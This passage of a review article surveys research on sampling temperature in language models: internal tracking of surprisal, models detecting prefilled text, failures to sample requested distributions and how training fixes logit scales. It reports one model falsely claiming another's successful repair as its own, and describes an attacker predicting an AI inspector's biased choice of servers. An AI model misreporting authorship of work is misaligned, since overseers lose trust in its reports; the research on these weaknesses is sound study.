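The earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an entropy of 0.83 nats, illustrates the relation when a is 0.2 and β is zero. If the decoder picks A, the surprisal is 0.41 nats and the next distribution has about 10 percent less entropy. If it picks C, the surprisal is 2.41 nats and the next distribution has about 38 percent more entropy.

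G. and Lindsey fitted the relation to 50 web passages in both the base and post-trained models, and to 20 chat prompts in the post-trained model. The sensitivity to surprise was similar in all three cases, but the constant β was near zero for web text in both models and strongly negative for chat. Post-training therefore added a drop in entropy in chat that occurs even when a token is no less surprising than expected, without making the model react more strongly to surprise. Surprise thus explains only part of the low entropy on a model's own text.

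The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the chat measurements come from the start of an answer, while the others come from running prose. The first word of an answer may be harder to predict than the word after it.

In the token experiment, entropy might also rise because of what the odd word means rather than because the network registers surprise, since an odd word can make the rest of a sentence harder for any reader to predict. To separate these explanations, G. and Lindsey changed the network's activations without changing the text. They grouped positions by the surprisal of the latest token and averaged the activations in each group. They then pushed the activations in the first 40 of Llama's 80 layers halfway from the overall average towards one group's average. Output entropy rose when they pushed towards a high-surprisal group and fell when they pushed towards a low-surprisal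 group.

A similar experiment on the network's record of its own entropy had almost no effect. Pushing the activations towards groups whose entropy ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. So although entropy can be read from the activations, the output barely depends on that record, whereas it does depend on the record of surprisal. The two experiments used different layers and strengths, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Both used few texts and only one model, and G. and Lindsey don't know how the surprisal record affects the output.

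### Temperature or only its traces

The result closest to the question of sampling comes from a base model with no post-training. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B continue web text at several temperatures, 20 times at each. At T = 1, the model's entropy stayed roughly level throughout the continuation. At lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, and at a high temperature it rose.

The fixed temperature can't explain why entropy kept falling. It sharpens or flattens every distribution by the same rule, which could shift entropy up or down but wouldn't cause a continuing decline. The network must have been responding to the tokens already chosen.

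The linear relation predicts the direction of the drift. At T = 1, the average surprisal of a sampled token equals the entropy of its distribution, so the excess averages zero, which isn't the case at other temperatures. Measured by the model's unaltered probabilities, the average surprisal in the three-token example is 0.56 nats at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.09 at T = 2, so the average excess is −33 percent, zero and +31 percent. With the same assumed sensitivity of 0.2, entropy would fall by about 7 percent after an average token at T = 0.5 and rise by about 6 percent at T = 2.

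An outside observer would also use excess surprisal to estimate the temperature. Excess surprisal is surprisal minus entropy, which equals the expected logit minus the logit of the token that appeared. Mikhaylovskiy's estimator compares the totals of those two logits over a text. G. and Lindsey were able to read the excess at the latest token from the activations, along with running averages of surprisal and entropy. The network therefore contains most of the quantities needed to estimate the temperature.

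There is no evidence that the network combines them into one. Some writers are more predictable than others, and a document that has held few surprises so far will probably hold few in the next paragraph. Pretraining therefore rewards a base model for adjusting its confidence to how surprising the text has been, even when no decoder is involved. Text sampled at T = 0.5 resembles the work of an unusually predictable writer, so the network sharpens its predictions, and the decoder then sharpens them again. A model that identified its decoder as the source of the pattern and compensated for it would have to flatten its predictions instead.

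Surprising tokens also have many causes besides temperature. A typing error, a change of subject or a passage by another author can all produce them at T = 1. A representation of temperature would have to distinguish it from these other causes. This is possible in principle, because temperature has the most effect where one token is clearly the most likely but others are plausible, whereas another author's text is surprising wherever the two writers' habits differ. Researchers could take texts that a model sampled at a high temperature and texts by another author, match them for average excess surprisal, and check whether the two kinds can still be distinguished from the model's activations. G. and Lindsey don't report a test of this kind. Until someone runs one, it is better to say that the network tracks the recent effects of temperature together with everything else that makes text surprising.

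Post-trained models may have even less evidence of temperature, because most tokens in their own answers are nearly certain and so provide little. The negative β in chat is a further problem, because if a model's entropy falls during an answer even at T = 1, falling entropy no longer indicates a low temperature.

### Asking whether an answer was its own

Information that changes a model's entropy may not be available to the model when it answers a question. In Comșa and Shanahan's study, for instance, Gemini based its verbal reports of temperature on style. G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama could say that someone else had written the start of its answer, and whether it used the surprisal record to do so.

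They first showed that the model settles on a topic before it writes anything. When they asked 50 times for a food and the reason it was interesting, the post-trained model chose from a much narrower range of foods than the base model. They then prefilled the answer with an opening such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the answer when the question had left the food open than when it had asked about haggis. The same happened with seven other kinds of topic, including sports and philosophers. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its choice was still open and the prefill narrowed it down.

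In the verbal test, G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer and end with a verdict on whether they had. As a transformer reads, it saves vectors called keys and values for each token, and it uses attention to retrieve information from them when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey then replaced the vectors for an open question ("Think of a food") with those for a specific one ("Describe haggis"), without changing the text.

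When the model had chosen its own topic, the replacement could, with the right timing, make it report a prefill that didn't exist for all eight kinds of topic. When the answer did begin with a prefill about haggis, the replacement made the model less likely to report the prefill, because the stored question now matched the answer. G. and Lindsey tested this second effect on the five kinds of topic where the model reliably noticed short prefills. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99 and fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

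The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. The model must therefore have compared its answer with the stored question at that point, rather than relying on a judgement it had made while writing. G. and Lindsey also split the change made by the replacement into two parts. The part along the surprisal and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The model's verbal verdict therefore doesn't come from the surprisal record that influences its entropy.

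The reasons a model gives for its verdict may not be the real ones. In a sample transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone, although the instructions had told it to look for changes of style. The replacement experiments suggest that a mismatch between the planned and actual topics can decide the verdict, regardless of the explanation the model gives.

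*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Lindsey, describes a similar check on Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the inserted word, the model became more likely to accept the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

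Timing matters because the model could have judged the word either by rereading the sentence and working out afresh whether "bread" was a likely reply, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. The result suggests that it used the earlier computation. Lindsey suggests that particular attention heads compare the word with the model's stored prediction, but does not identify them. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable.

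Such a check would matter for sampling because a decoder can also choose a word to which the model gave a low probability. At a high temperature, the model might disown a word sampled from its own probabilities, just as it disowns one that an experimenter inserted. None of these experiments tested this. If it did, the model would have detected a mismatch between the word and its prediction, without being able to tell an experimenter's edit from an unlikely sample.

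### Style, success and stray formatting

A model can often recognise a text's author without any internal record of how the text was produced. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked which model had written it. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for at least 97 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They rarely named the exact model, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. These models were mostly identifying the style of other models, so a model that correctly identifies its own text could be using the same skill.

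Studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that ten models were close to chance at naming which of the ten had written a text. Some scored well when asked only whether a text was their own, but only because they nearly always said no. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of the disagreement to the form of the question. Models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one, and were close to chance on single texts placed in the assistant's turn, where a model's own output normally appears. They also tended to claim whichever text they considered better. A strong model can therefore pick its own answer from a pair by choosing the better one, without recognising it as its own.

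Surprisal alone can also be a weak guide to authorship. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' own summaries of news articles with human ones. A simple classifier using the models' activations could tell them apart. A threshold on perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) did not reliably beat chance for Llama models unless the calculation included the prompt. The prompt matters because how surprising an answer is depends on the question, as it did with the "crazy" sentences about elephants.

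Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognize text they didn't write when it appears in their own turn, the setting closest to ordinary generation. They asked about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way seven times out of seven. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and later asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 depended on where the text was inserted and how closely it imitated the model.

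| Inserted text | Detected | Detected when the insertion imitated samples of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of its reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of its answer | 35% | 0% |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89 percent of the inserted reasoning and wrongly flagged up to 4 percent of its own text, depending on the type of text. Claude Opus 4.5 never wrongly flagged its own text, while Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of its own reasoning. Four of the eight models detected almost no insertions, although some of them could when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1 percent of insertions in capital letters and 96 percent of those in a cutesy internet dialect.

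These rates depend on the test setup. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before its verdict raised its accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72 to 96 percent, averaged over altered and untouched text. When the question didn't mention tampering, accuracy fell. Style was a major cue for the three Claude models, which detected far more insertions after another model had rephrased them. The test's formatting also made some insertions easier to detect. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, its explanation mentioned an unusual structure 97 percent of the time, mainly a visible marker around the reasoning that the model rarely produces for casual questions.

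Longer transcripts of software work introduced other false cues. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." In other transcripts, the testing software had attached hidden tags to another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

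Even models that can detect a replacement rarely mention it without being asked. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which text from another source had replaced one of the assistant's messages, and asked them to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its replies, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the best of the 14 at rating which messages were replacements.

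## Can a model produce a requested distribution of outputs?

A model that had inferred its temperature could use that information only by changing the probabilities it gives to tokens, so it matters how precisely it can set them. Researchers measure this by asking a model to pick a random number from 1 to 20, or to answer "heads" 70 percent of the time, and comparing the request with the model's probabilities or with its answers over many separate runs. Calibration here means agreement between the requested probabilities and the ones the model produces. This differs from calibrated confidence, where a model that is 70 percent sure is right 70 percent of the time.

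To meet the first request at T = 1, the model has to give each of the twenty numbers a probability of 5 percent, so their logits must be equal and those of all other tokens much lower. For the second, the logit of "heads" has to exceed that of "tails" by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Errors show only in the frequencies of answers across runs, and a model that starts every run from the same prompt can't correct them because it has no record of its earlier answers.

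### Marbles, coins and favourite numbers

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models short stories that each implied a probability. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent, but the correct probability was 50.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever option came first in the story, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the one that came second. On the stories with two options, a rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous option did better than every model.

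Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made the models more likely to give a valid answer by naming one of the colours. But it also cut the entropy of their choices to roughly half that of calibrated answers.

People are also bad at choosing randomly. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers and three GPT models play 100-round coin-matching games against a simple program that tried to predict each choice from the earlier ones. A perfectly random player would win half the rounds. The people won 33 percent and the models won between 33 and 40 percent. On a statistical test for randomness, 98 percent of computer-generated sequences passed, compared with 19 to 43 percent of the models' sequences and 7 percent of the people's. So these 2024 models were about as predictable as people, though the sample included only 44 human games.

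Later models still favour certain numbers. Ansari found that 3 was the most common answer for a number from 1 to 5 in 30 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned models, and that 7 was the most common for a number from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33. For a number from 1 to 100, the top answer was most often 42. In all 15 pairs that allowed a comparison, the instruction-tuned model's answers were less uniform than its base model's. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same contrast in Olmo 3 7B. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the base model gave each one between 6 and 14 percent, while the reasoning model put 69 percent on the digit 3.

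An attacker could exploit these habits. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to choose which of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker succeeds 75 percent of the time against a truly random inspector, but would have succeeded 97 to 99.9 percent of the time against the Gemini models by learning which server they inspected least often. In tests with other distributions, the models described the target correctly in their written reasoning but then failed to sample from it.

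The broadest test is *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), which has 448 tasks, such as drawing from a named distribution, predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers, or shuffling a short list. A model answers each task 100 times in separate runs, and passes if a lenient statistical test can't distinguish its answers from real draws. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5 percent, although Sonnet would have passed 98 percent if the test had used only two answers per task. Letting four of the models reason first raised their scores by at most 3.5 percentage points.

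A March 2026 study found that some frontier models can act at low rates when asked to, even though average scores on this kind of request are low.

Models do better when they can see their earlier answers. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous picks, it chose each digit about equally often overall. But it tended to avoid digits it had just used, which a random process would not do. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the same pattern in sequences from post-trained models, where the most common number of repeats is zero.

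### Why temperature can't repair a wrong distribution

In most of these failures, models put too much probability on a favourite output, so raising the temperature sometimes helps. Nemotron 3 Super's pass rate on the text and code tasks in *UnpredictaBench* was 5 percent at T = 0.1 and 40 percent at T = 1.2. But temperature can only make the token probabilities more or less even. It can't change their order, because it divides every logit by the same positive number.

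Suppose a user asks for A 20 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 30 percent, and the model's logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier three-token example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| T = 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| T = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| T = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| T = 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Limit of infinite T | 33% | 33% | 33% |

B should be the most common answer, but it never overtakes A, and its share never exceeds a third. Even with the right ranking, adjusting the temperature doesn't always produce the requested distribution. If the user had asked for 50, 30 and 20 percent, T = 2 would have come within two percentage points. But no temperature would have produced 60, 20 and 20 percent, because B stays ahead of C at every finite temperature.

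The rule holds for single tokens. Temperature can change which of two multi-token answers is more likely, because the decoder applies it to one token at a time, but this change depends on how the answers divide into tokens, not on what the user requested.

A uniform distribution is the only target that temperature can, in principle, always reach. Parhar (2025), in *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, asked the small model Phi-2 for a number from 1 to 20 and got very uneven probabilities, which become equal as the temperature goes to infinity. This works only if the decoder excludes every token that isn't one of the twenty numbers, as Parhar's calculation did. Otherwise, every other token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely too.

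The same problem arises at finite temperatures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on a task with a 70/30 target, the gap between a model's two highest logits was 6.5 without any instruction about the distribution. Adding the instruction widened the gap to 14.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to one. Reducing it to 0.85, the correct gap for a 70/30 split, would take a temperature of about 17, but the API allowed at most 2. If 100,000 other tokens had logits 20 below the top one, they would almost never appear at T = 1, but at T = 17 they would be chosen so often that either of the two intended answers would appear only about once in 20,000 draws.

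### Training a model to sample

The failures could mean that a network can't set its probabilities accurately, or only that its training hasn't taught it to. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* by fine-tuning twelve open models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. Each of the 1,988 training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, and together the prompts covered 24 families of distributions.

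They compared two kinds of training target. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.5 for the number 7, 0.2 for 12 and 0.3 for 15, and the model writes one digit per token. Soft-target training calculates the correct probabilities for each token and trains the model to match them. In this example, the first digit should be 7 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. Hard-target training makes 32 fresh draws from the distribution for each prompt and trains the model to predict each number drawn. The model isn't shown the probabilities, so it has to learn them from how often each number appears. Hard-target training used about ten times as many updates as soft-target training.

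The main test had 36 prompts, three from each of 12 families that the models had not trained on. They included weighted coins, a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities, and a distribution with four peaks. Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times at T = 1 with no cut-off. To measure the error, Baldelli and colleagues sorted the valid answers, compared each with the value the target distribution would have at that rank, and averaged the differences. They divided the result by the distance between the target's 5th and 95th percentiles, so that wide and narrow distributions count equally. For a coin with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the error is the difference between the actual and requested shares of heads, so a model that always answered heads when asked for 70 percent heads would score 0.3.

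The table gives the median error across the 12 families and the accuracy on 100 school arithmetic problems for the four models the team compared in most detail.

| Model | Error before | Soft | Hard | Arithmetic before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
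| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 62% | 2% | 3% |

Across the twelve models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. A few absurd answers roughly doubled GPT-OSS's starting error. One was a 32-digit number where the right answer was usually 0, 1 or 2. The sharp drop in GPT-OSS's arithmetic performance is harder to dismiss. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning made models less likely to reason at length, which would hurt their performance on multi-step problems.

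When the team rephrased the request in three ways, every fine-tuned model's worst result was still better than its original version's best, so the models had learned more than the wording of the prompts. The training also carried over to requests with no stated distribution. Qwen3 14B, asked 100 times for a random city, animal or similar item, gave on average 11 different answers before the training and 49 after soft-target training. But more variety doesn't guarantee calibration. An earlier recipe trained models only to choose uniformly from lists, and when the team applied it to three of these models, the error in their token probabilities stayed more than five times as high as after soft-target training.

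Changing the temperature was no substitute for fine-tuning. The team ran the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. At a temperature of 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30 percent of the time. Even when the team chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, ten of the twelve models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions.

So the ability is trainable but still rough. An error of 0.1 on a weighted coin means being off by ten percentage points. *Sample What You Say* (2026) has since trained models to sample from distributions they state themselves. Base models are usually closer to uniform from the start, which fits the calibration models learn in pretraining.

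### Two sources of randomness

Baldelli and colleagues trained and tested their models at T = 1, and the calibration holds only at that temperature. A model that assigns "heads" a probability of 70 percent will answer heads 84 percent of the time at T = 0.5 and 60 percent at T = 2. Under greedy decoding, it always answers heads. Top-p sampling also distorts the distribution. With p = 0.9, the decoder never picks the rarer side of a 95/5 coin.

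A model with information about its temperature could compensate for it. To produce heads 70 percent of the time at T = 0.5, the model would have to give "heads" a probability of about 60 percent, which sampling at that temperature would raise to 70. This correction is impossible under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. None of these experiments tested whether any model makes such a correction.

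A model can also randomise by computing its answer from something it has already written. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) prompts the model to write an arbitrary string of characters and then derive the answer from it by a fixed rule. For a fair coin, the rule might be to add up the characters' numerical codes and answer heads if the total is odd. The final token can then have a probability of nearly 100 percent, because the randomness came earlier, when the decoder sampled the string.

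This works even if the model favours some characters. Suppose that each character's code is odd with probability q, independently of the others. For a string of n characters, the probability of an odd total is

½ × (1 − (1 − 2q)^n)

With q = 0.7, one character gives heads 70 percent of the time, two give 42 percent, four give 49 percent, and eight give 50 percent to within 0.05 percentage points. The biases largely cancel out, which may be why *String Seed of Thought* found that the randomness improved as the model reasoned for longer. Real characters are not independent, so a model that keeps writing the same familiar string would gain much less from making it longer.

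The next table compares the two methods for a model that is perfectly calibrated at T = 1 and a string of eight such characters.

| Decoding | Direct answer, 70% heads requested | Computed from a string, 50% heads requested |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 60% | 50% |
| T = 1 | 70% | 50% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% | 47% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0.5, doubling the string to 16 characters brings the share of heads back to 49.9 percent. A long enough string has this effect even if the model has no information about the temperature.

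Neither method works under greedy decoding. When asked directly, the model always gives its most likely answer. With the string method, it writes the same string every time it receives the same prompt, so its answer is also the same every time, though it can be either side of the coin. In the example, all eight characters have odd values, so their total is even and the result is always tails. A different prompt could lead to a different string and the other answer, so answers could still vary across prompts.

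In practice, models are often better at converting a random number into a sample than at generating the random number. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it into digits or draws from a normal distribution that passed the statistical tests. When a model had to generate the number itself, it kept producing the same few numbers. Biases can cancel out over a long string, but not in a single number.

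*String Seed of Thought* reports nearly ideal results for highly capable models. Baldelli and colleagues found the method unreliable in the smaller models they tested. It reduced Qwen3 14B's error from 0.25 to 0.16 on six of the held-out families, but only 60 percent of that model's answers were valid, and only 4 percent of Qwen3 4B's answers were valid. Soft-target training reduced the 14B model's error on the same families to 0.08.

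A model that can run code can get its randomness from outside the decoder. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models do this, and the models wrote sensible programs that called a random number generator. The results were still not random, apparently because the system running the programs started the generator from the same state each time. The answers became more reliable only when the prompt also told the models to seed the generator from the clock, and Gemini 2.5 did not always follow that instruction.

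## What does training teach a model about its sampler?

The fine-tuned models that learned to answer heads 70 percent of the time did so only at T = 1, although no training example mentioned temperature. This temperature came from the training program, which computed the model's probabilities at T = 1 before comparing them with the target. Pretraining and reinforcement learning also tie a model's logits to a temperature, and we can calculate how in simple cases.

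### Why pretraining favours T = 1

At each position in a training text, the program penalises the model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is called the log loss. Suppose one context appears many times in the data, followed by "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent. If the model gives "tea" a probability of q, its average loss is

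−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is 0.76 nats at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.61, its minimum, at q = 0.7. With any number of possible tokens, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper.

A gap of 0.85 between the two logits gives "tea" 70 percent at T = 1. If the training program divided the logits by 2 before computing the loss, training would widen the gap to 1.69, and sampling at T = 2 rather than T = 1 would reproduce the data. T = 1 is therefore a convention of the training program, and the network can become calibrated at that setting without any information about temperature.

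### How generated text drifts away from the data

Log loss scores a model's predictions one token at a time on text that people wrote. When a model generates text, it continues from its own tokens, and small errors can build up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this buildup by comparing a model's entropy as it generates with its log loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, as they would be for a perfect model.

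Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with roughly half a billion to 70 billion parameters, on continuing Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Log loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. G. and Lindsey saw roughly level entropy at T = 1 in a similar test, but they could more easily have missed a slow rise because they used 20 continuations, whereas Cao and colleagues averaged 5,000.

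Larger models did barely better than smaller ones on the prose tasks. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which generation goes wrong whenever the decoder draws a token that appeared only once in training. Human language has so many rare items that more data keeps adding new ones. At the scaling rate they measured for recent models on prose, a model would have to be roughly 50 million times as large to cut the error to a tenth. The error fell faster on code, which has fewer rare items.

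Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. In the tea example, T = 0.8 raises the probability of "tea" to 74 percent. Entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.57 nats, but the loss rises by about 0.005 because the model now gives "coffee" too little probability. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised the loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy rather than too much. At T = 1, those models now produce less varied text than people write.

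Cao and colleagues prove that an algorithm could, in principle, correct the entropy without raising the log loss, by adjusting each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Their algorithm would be impractical to run because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

### Calibrated answers after post-training

Post-training also affects calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives to an answer matches the answer's chance of being right. The standard reference for this effect is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites it for the finding that post-training can hurt calibration even as accuracy improves, and predicts that the problem will persist until developers routinely measure calibration.

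Recent measurements on open models agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Post-training raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. The base models mostly gave low probabilities to their wrong answers, but the post-trained models often gave probabilities close to 1 to answers they had made up.

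Calibration seems to depend more on the type of loss than on whether a model has been post-trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base Mistral 7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training, which uses a loss that isn't proper. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning brought their calibration error down to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning left it at 0.135.

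The chat format also contributes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes models that assign more confidence to an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. It also points to reward models, which often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. These results don't measure how well calibrated the best models of late 2026 are, but they give no reason to treat T = 1 as special after post-training.

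### How a training temperature ends up in the logits

Besides rewarding good answers, many reinforcement learning recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a single choice among several options, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π_i r_i − β Σ π_i ln(π_i / ref_i)

Here π_i is the probability the trained model gives to option i, r_i is its reward and ref_i is its probability under the reference. The second sum is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, called the KL divergence, and β sets how much it counts. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

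ln π*_i = ln ref_i + r_i / β + constant

The best distribution, π*, is therefore proportional to ref × exp(r / β). *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for complete answers. For example, if the reference gives two options equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.455, then π* gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Now suppose the decoder samples the training answers at temperature T, and the program also divides the logits by T when it computes the probabilities it is adjusting. The distribution that earns the rewards is then the one at temperature T, a distinction that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out formally. That distribution still has the same optimum, so if z_i is the logit of option i,

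z_i / T = ln π*_i + constant

z_i = T × ln π*_i + constant

The logits have absorbed the temperature as a change of scale. If someone later runs the model at a different temperature T′, the probability of each option becomes proportional to

(π*_i)^(T / T′)

The table applies this to the 0.9 and 0.1 target.

| Training temperature | Gap between logits | Run at 0.6 | Run at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
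| 0.6 | 1.32 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 2.20 | 0.975 / 0.025 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 2.64 | 0.988 / 0.012 | 0.93 / 0.07 |

Each model matches the target at its own training temperature. The model trained at T = 0.6 picks the worse option twice as often as intended when run at T = 1. This calculation assumes the reference probabilities stay fixed. If the program also divides the reference model's logits by T, the target changes with the training temperature.

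Three things limit how far this applies to real training. The first is that answers consist of many tokens. A flexible enough network can still match the best distribution over complete answers at its training temperature, but changing the temperature afterwards adjusts each token's distribution separately. In the earlier two-word example, squaring the probabilities of complete answers and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise the probability of the answer starting with Y from 0.40 to 0.82, whereas decoding at T = 0.5 lowers it to 0.31.

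Another limit is that many recipes leave out the penalty. The best policy is then to put all the probability on rewarded answers, and the gap between their logits and the others grows as long as training continues. The training temperature affects the path to that policy, but the formula no longer gives a finite final gap. Temperature also matters less when an answer has nearly all the probability. A model that gives an answer 99.9999 percent probability at its training temperature of 0.6 still gives it 99.97 percent at 1.0.

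The last limit is that some programs sample at one temperature and compute the loss at another, which separately affects entropy.

### Testing the scale change

The most direct test comes from supervised training. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own solutions to programming problems, without checking whether they were correct. Samples drawn at temperature T follow the model's original probabilities raised to the power 1/T. The log loss, computed at temperature 1, pushes the fine-tuned model to match those samples. It can do this by dividing its original logits by T. Sampling from the fine-tuned model at temperature T′ then divides the logits by T′ as well, so the effective temperature is T × T′.

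The reinforcement learning formula, by contrast, divides the training temperature by the running temperature. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two options at T = 1 should become sharper when fine-tuned on its own samples at 0.6, moving to 0.975 and 0.025 at T = 1. Reinforcement learning at 0.6 towards a target of 0.9 and 0.1 should produce a model that is flatter than the target at T = 1. We therefore can't tell which way the logits moved just from knowing that a developer trained at a low temperature.

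Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct on samples drawn at five temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, then ran each version at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Without a cut-off such as top-p, the product of the training and sampling temperatures accounted for 75 percent of the variation in accuracy, and accuracy peaked when the product was about 1.2. This supports the derivation only indirectly, because they compared accuracy rather than probabilities.

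When Zhang and colleagues also cut off unlikely tokens in the training samples, the product no longer explained the results as well, and accuracy rose further. The best version in this search solved 49.7 percent of the test problems, against 42.4 percent for the original model. Changing the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5 percent. They argue that training on these samples removes stray tokens where the code allows only one continuation, but keeps the alternatives where several would work. A cut-off in the training data can thus have a lasting effect on the weights, even when the decoder no longer applies one.

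Reinforcement learning experiments provide a weaker test. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on mathematics at three temperatures and tested each version at a temperature of 0.6. They measured entropy after applying the training temperature. The scores are percentages on AIME, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

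| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | Starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | Falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

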